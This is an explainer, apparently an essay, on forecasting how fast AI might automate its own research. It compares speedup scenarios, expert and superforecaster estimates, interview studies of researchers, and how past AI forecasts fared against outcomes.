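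| What continues | Speedup in May 2027 | Speedup in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| It gains 0.5 every six months | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| It grows by the same percentage | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| The part above 1 grows 3.5-fold every six months | 3.5 | 9.6 |

All three are consistent with the two starting figures. The first might be hard to distinguish from a good year for hiring and chips, while the last would mean almost ten years of progress in one year.

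### Asking experts directly

In METR's August 2025 pilot study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the pace of AI progress would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave 8%.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of about 60% for three years of progress in a single year is compatible with the experts' answer of 20%, because it assumes that AI has already taken over the research. Someone who accepted their estimate and saw a one-in-three chance of that happening by 2029 would also arrive at 20%, ignoring the chance of a threefold speedup before full automation.

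In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI R&D happening without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. By this he meant an AI that could plausibly build its own successor. He gave no figure for how fast progress would then be. He argued in Import AI that most AI research is engineering and that AI can already do much of that engineering. He expected someone to demonstrate the whole process with a smaller model within a year or two.

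Ten years after AlphaGo's "Move 37", AI had not produced a more impressive insight, and Clark considered this slight evidence against his view. That evidence is weaker now that AI has solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. But a proof is easier to check than a new research direction, so the main doubt about AI's research taste remains.

Interviews can show why researchers disagree, but they are a poor measure of how common each view is. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Yet sixteen expressed some scepticism about explosive growth because of technical limits.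 Eleven mentioned limits on compute, and fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, often expecting the ideas to be harder to automate.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. Company researchers have seen progress up close, and several arguments they once heard against it turned out to be wrong. But both groups also have reasons for their views that have little to do with evidence. Company researchers have a financial interest in progress, and people who believe it will be rapid are more likely to join these companies. Academics said that their colleagues could regard people who talk about an intelligence explosion as crackpots.

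The sample is also unlikely to be representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 were recruited through personal contacts and recommendations. The study also defined automated AI research as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to building leading models, which requires much less than replacing human researchers, so participants could agree that it was coming without agreeing on whether it would bring a sudden break.

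Larger surveys have a different problem, which is that many respondents have probably not thought about the question enough to hold a consistent view. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The answers also changed a great deal when the survey asked for the probability by a given year instead of the year for a given probability.

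### Why the same evidence supports opposite forecasts

More information about current AI might not resolve the experts' disagreement. At their workshop in July 2025, Toner and colleagues found that participants misunderstood one another because they imagined automation differently. Besides the explosion and the fizzle, Toner and colleagues also describe two other patterns. In one, AI speeds up some tasks, but the remaining tasks still limit progress. In the other, the "expanding pie", each round of automation reveals new work that only people can do, so humans remain essential even though progress may be very fast.

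Suppose AI takes over half of the work in AI research and does it almost instantly, so research goes twice as fast. People who expect an explosion and people who expect a bottleneck would both have predicted this doubling. The first group would expect the faster research to automate the other half soon, while the second would think AI had done the easy half. They would agree about the data until AI either automated the hardest tasks or failed to.

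Apparent weaknesses can also be interpreted in different ways. At the time of the workshop, AI models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone expecting slow progress could take this as evidence of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could call it a software problem that developers would soon fix, allowing the models to use abilities they already had.

Some evidence could still distinguish between these views. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether human researchers keep finding new kinds of work, and how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, proposing ideas and setting a research strategy. A long delay between the later steps would be evidence against an explosion and a short one evidence for it, although a short delay might become visible only just before full automation.

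### How past forecasts have done

Recent predictions of AI progress have been too cautious on the whole. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
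| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, also above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | September 2026 |

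Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Their predictions for the next six months would have been good forecasts for the next six to 18 months. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far.

Even people who follow AI closely have underestimated its progress. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By early March, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By November, the best models could do tasks that take a person about a working week.

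Such scores depend heavily on which forecasts are chosen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the loudest public predictions, found that only one of the five it could settle by August had come true. Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was among the failures. Five hand-picked predictions are only weak evidence that people who make bold claims in public do worse than people who answer a forecasting panel's questions.

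*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred, though it was closer than most forecasts. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on its measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and by August their group had raised this to between 70% and 90%. Revenue had grown faster than predicted, but AI's contribution to AI research was behind schedule, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. In November, the group estimated that this contribution was five months ahead of schedule. Such a rapid change suggests both that progress was fast and that the measurements were poor.

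Todd's results are a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI is about to slow down, but they are much weaker evidence for a break. Most of his questions were about how far a trend would go in a year or two, whereas a forecast of a break depends on factors such as the return to research and how well labour can replace compute. Forecasters' underestimates of benchmark scores support an explosion if the cause was unusually high returns to research, but not if companies simply spent more or found a better training method.

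Todd attributes his errors mostly to how he read trends. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he guessed somewhere between the old rate and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, when it can take as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He admits that he also gave too little weight to further acceleration. His forecasts improved once he corrected the first two mistakes, so anyone who now moves every forecast earlier because past ones were too late may be correcting the same mistakes twice.

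The superforecasters' 8% deserves some extra doubt because superforecasters were among those who underestimated AI most. But it hasn't been proved wrong, since METR's best estimate is a doubling at one company and the question was about a threefold acceleration by 2029.

The AI Futures group's forecast of less than 4% is a more direct test, because it concerned how much AI would speed up its own development. If METR is right, even people who expected an intelligence explosion underestimated how soon AI would make a large difference to research. This is one result from one company, and it concerns the period before full automation. Forecasts of what happens after full automation can't be tested until a company reaches it.
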